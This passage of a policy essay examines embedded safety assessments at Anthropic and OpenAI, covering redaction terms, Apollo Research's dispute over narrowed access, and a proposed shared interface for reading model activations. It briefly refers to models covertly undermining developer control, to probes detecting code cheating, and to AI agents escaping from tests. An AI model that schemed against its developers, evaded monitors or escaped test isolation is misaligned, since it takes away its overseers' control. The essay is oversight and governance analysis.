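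METR publishes its own reports, and Anthropic can't veto them. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) quotes terms that let Anthropic require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

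The architecture category could directly affect research on internals. Suppose METR ran the cheating experiment on Claude and found that a probe worked. Anthropic might let METR publish the probe's accuracy but not which layer the probe read or how many layers the model has. Other researchers would then lack much of the information that a reporting standard covers.

The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it's a pity that nobody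 else can examine it.

Gyges objected in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of inspectors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors.

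### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme a month after Anthropic's. The table combines the terms that Mowshowitz quotes with the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
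| Goodfire | Training runs, debugging and alignment | Unclear | Model internals | Findings as the work goes on |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | One report, on released models only |

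Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the working conditions. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and supplies their devices, workspace and computing power, but doesn't pay them. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

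Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

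Only Goodfire's published terms mention model internals. Using Goodfire's platform on OpenAI's models requires connecting it to OpenAI's private code, which is a large part of writing an adapter. OpenAI evidently considers this worth the effort when its own staff benefit. But neither company has published which models or layers the platform can read, or whether it can change activations, so an outside researcher can't tell what another group would need to repeat Goodfire's findings.

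Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though OpenAI clearly remains an important customer or partner.

### How Apollo's access narrowed

The first public dispute came within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued.

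Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement, because OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised selected public and unreleased models, in the plural, as well as training checkpoints, monitoring systems and access to researchers. The word "selected" gave OpenAI wide discretion over which models to provide and how many, but if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo still got less than OpenAI had promised.

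The narrower scope would also make Apollo's task nearly impossible. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research set out to learn whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Studying part of one training run can't answer the last three questions. Nightingale's researchers reached a similar conclusion in a memo.

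Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions. Apollo had also said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), but it went ahead anyway. Its contract preserved the right to describe the limits publicly, which is how outsiders know about the dispute.

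A published list of the calls each model version supports would have left less to argue about. Before signing, Apollo could have named the calls and checkpoints it needed, and anyone could have checked whether OpenAI provided them.

### GovAI's case for embedded assessments

Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that having evaluators work on site lets a developer give them deeper access with less risk. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, which a thief could also use. They consider this danger especially serious for interfaces that expose activations or fine-tuning. On site, the developer can supply the devices, escort visitors and check what they take away.

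They recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have the same access as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. A developer that refuses a request should explain why. At a minimum, the evaluators would cover the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

The best evidence for this approach is the flaw that METR found in March. The flaw was in the code that labels an agent's traffic, and even full access to Claude's activations would not have revealed it. But the findings published so far from embedded assessments concern monitoring, incidents and the pace of research, not whether evaluators can study a model's internals better on site than through an interface.

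### A first step or a substitute?

Embedded assessments could prepare companies for a shared interface. Through them, companies are learning to vet outsiders, agree on redactions and settle disputes, which they would also need to do for a remote service. If evaluators get the same access as senior alignment researchers, that access should eventually include activations, since those researchers use them.

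They could also make a shared interface less likely, because a developer that hosts six evaluators can say it already gives outsiders access. Six people from METR and six from Apollo are very few beside the 1,200 members of NDIF's online community, and most academics will never get to work inside OpenAI. Evaluators also learn methods that depend on one company's tools, and so far outsiders have had little they could repeat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

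Substitution looks more likely on current terms, because the published agreements don't require either side to produce a tool that anyone else can use. New contract terms could change this with little effort. METR has access at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it could run the same experiment at both. Each company would write an adapter for the residual stream at a few depths, and METR would supply the 400 snippets of honest and cheating code, a script and the test transcripts. METR would publish only how well the probes ranked cheating above honest work. This would test the specification on two closed models without either company exposing its activations over the internet.

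### Why developers might refuse

The engineering work is the easiest objection to answer, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already done part of it for their own purposes. They would still have to support researchers. During the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff had to help repeatedly, by explaining how they had built the datasets and by finding more transcripts. Standard calls and good documentation would reduce this work for each study, but opening the service to more researchers would also increase the number of studies.

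Secrecy is a harder problem, because a rival could learn something from almost any detailed result. Anthropic treats architecture as grounds for redaction. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that evaluators wait before joining a competitor, as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An interface could return scores instead of vectors where scores are enough, but developers have a fair case for excluding some other calls.

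Security worries have grown since AI agents began escaping from tests. In a statement on outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI promised to review how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how it isolates models and stops tests. The danger comes mainly from models that can act. A probe that reads activations from a fixed transcript gives the model no tools or network connection, so it needs fewer precautions than a hacking test. Stolen credentials remain a problem, so a host could start by offering the service only on its own premises.

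Fear of unwelcome findings is the objection developers are least likely to admit. An evaluator's records can end up in court. A judge ordered Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While access remains voluntary, a company that opens its models to evaluators takes a risk that secretive rivals avoid. Charnock, Williams and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. They suggest ways to limit the harm, such as letting developers correct errors and publish a response. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication, but companies would then withdraw from the studies the public most needs to see.

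### Why they might agree

The strongest commercial reason to adopt a shared interface is help with debugging. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". If outsiders found such problems earlier, even an expensive interface could pay for itself. But a company can get most of this benefit by hiring one good contractor, as OpenAI has done or nearly done with Goodfire. A shared interface adds value beyond that only if many independent groups find problems that one contractor would miss. It is plausible that they would, since researchers disagree about which methods work, but nobody has tested this on a frontier model.

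Credibility is a clearer reason for developers to adopt a shared interface. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but its redactions mean readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Results that a second group could repeat would convince more people. But a company also gets favourable headlines for announcing a modest pilot, though Apollo's public complaint has made this somewhat riskier.

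Preparing for regulation gives developers only a limited reason to adopt the interface. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it, and California's SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. An auditor could do much of this work with documents and interviews. OpenAI also has a political reason to adopt it. Faisal reports that OpenAI resists government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that outside organisations can do the job. OpenAI would find this harder to argue if those organisations complained that they had too little access.

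### What would make adoption likely

A legal duty would do the most to get developers to adopt a standard interface, because it would remove the advantage of keeping model internals closed. The European Commission could probably already require developers to give its own experts narrow access, but a right of access for university researchers would probably need a new law.

A large buyer could get a similar result by contract. A government department or a bank, for example, could require that its auditor be able to run the same 20 reference experiments on every model it buys. Developers that wanted the contract would then have a reason to support the same calls, as they did when customers wanted OpenAI's chat format. So far there is little sign that buyers want this. They would first need evidence that reading activations catches failures that ordinary tests miss, and AuditBench provides little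 so far.

One developer could adopt an interface sooner. Anthropic is the most likely to do so, since it already has monitors that read activations and the most open terms for embedded evaluators. It could begin by giving a few vetted groups access to a retired model, one layer at a time. This might raise the state of the art that other signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have to match. But the same rule gives a cautious company a reason not to go first, because generous access offered as an experiment could become the minimum it has to provide.

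A shared security design would make that first move less frightening. OpenAI has promised to bring national institutes, evaluators and other developers together to agree on practices for high-risk tests. The same group could decide how to handle credentials, download limits and logs for research on internals. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. Google's double-blind pilot has since shown that the hardware approach can work for a small proprietary model. These measures would remove a legitimate reason for refusing outside scrutiny, though they would not make a reluctant developer want it.

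Unless the law or a buyer requires a standard interface, most developers will probably keep choosing their own evaluators in 2027 and writing separate terms for each. One company might open an older model to a wider group. Developers would all offer their current models through the same interface only if refusing had worse consequences for them than it does now.
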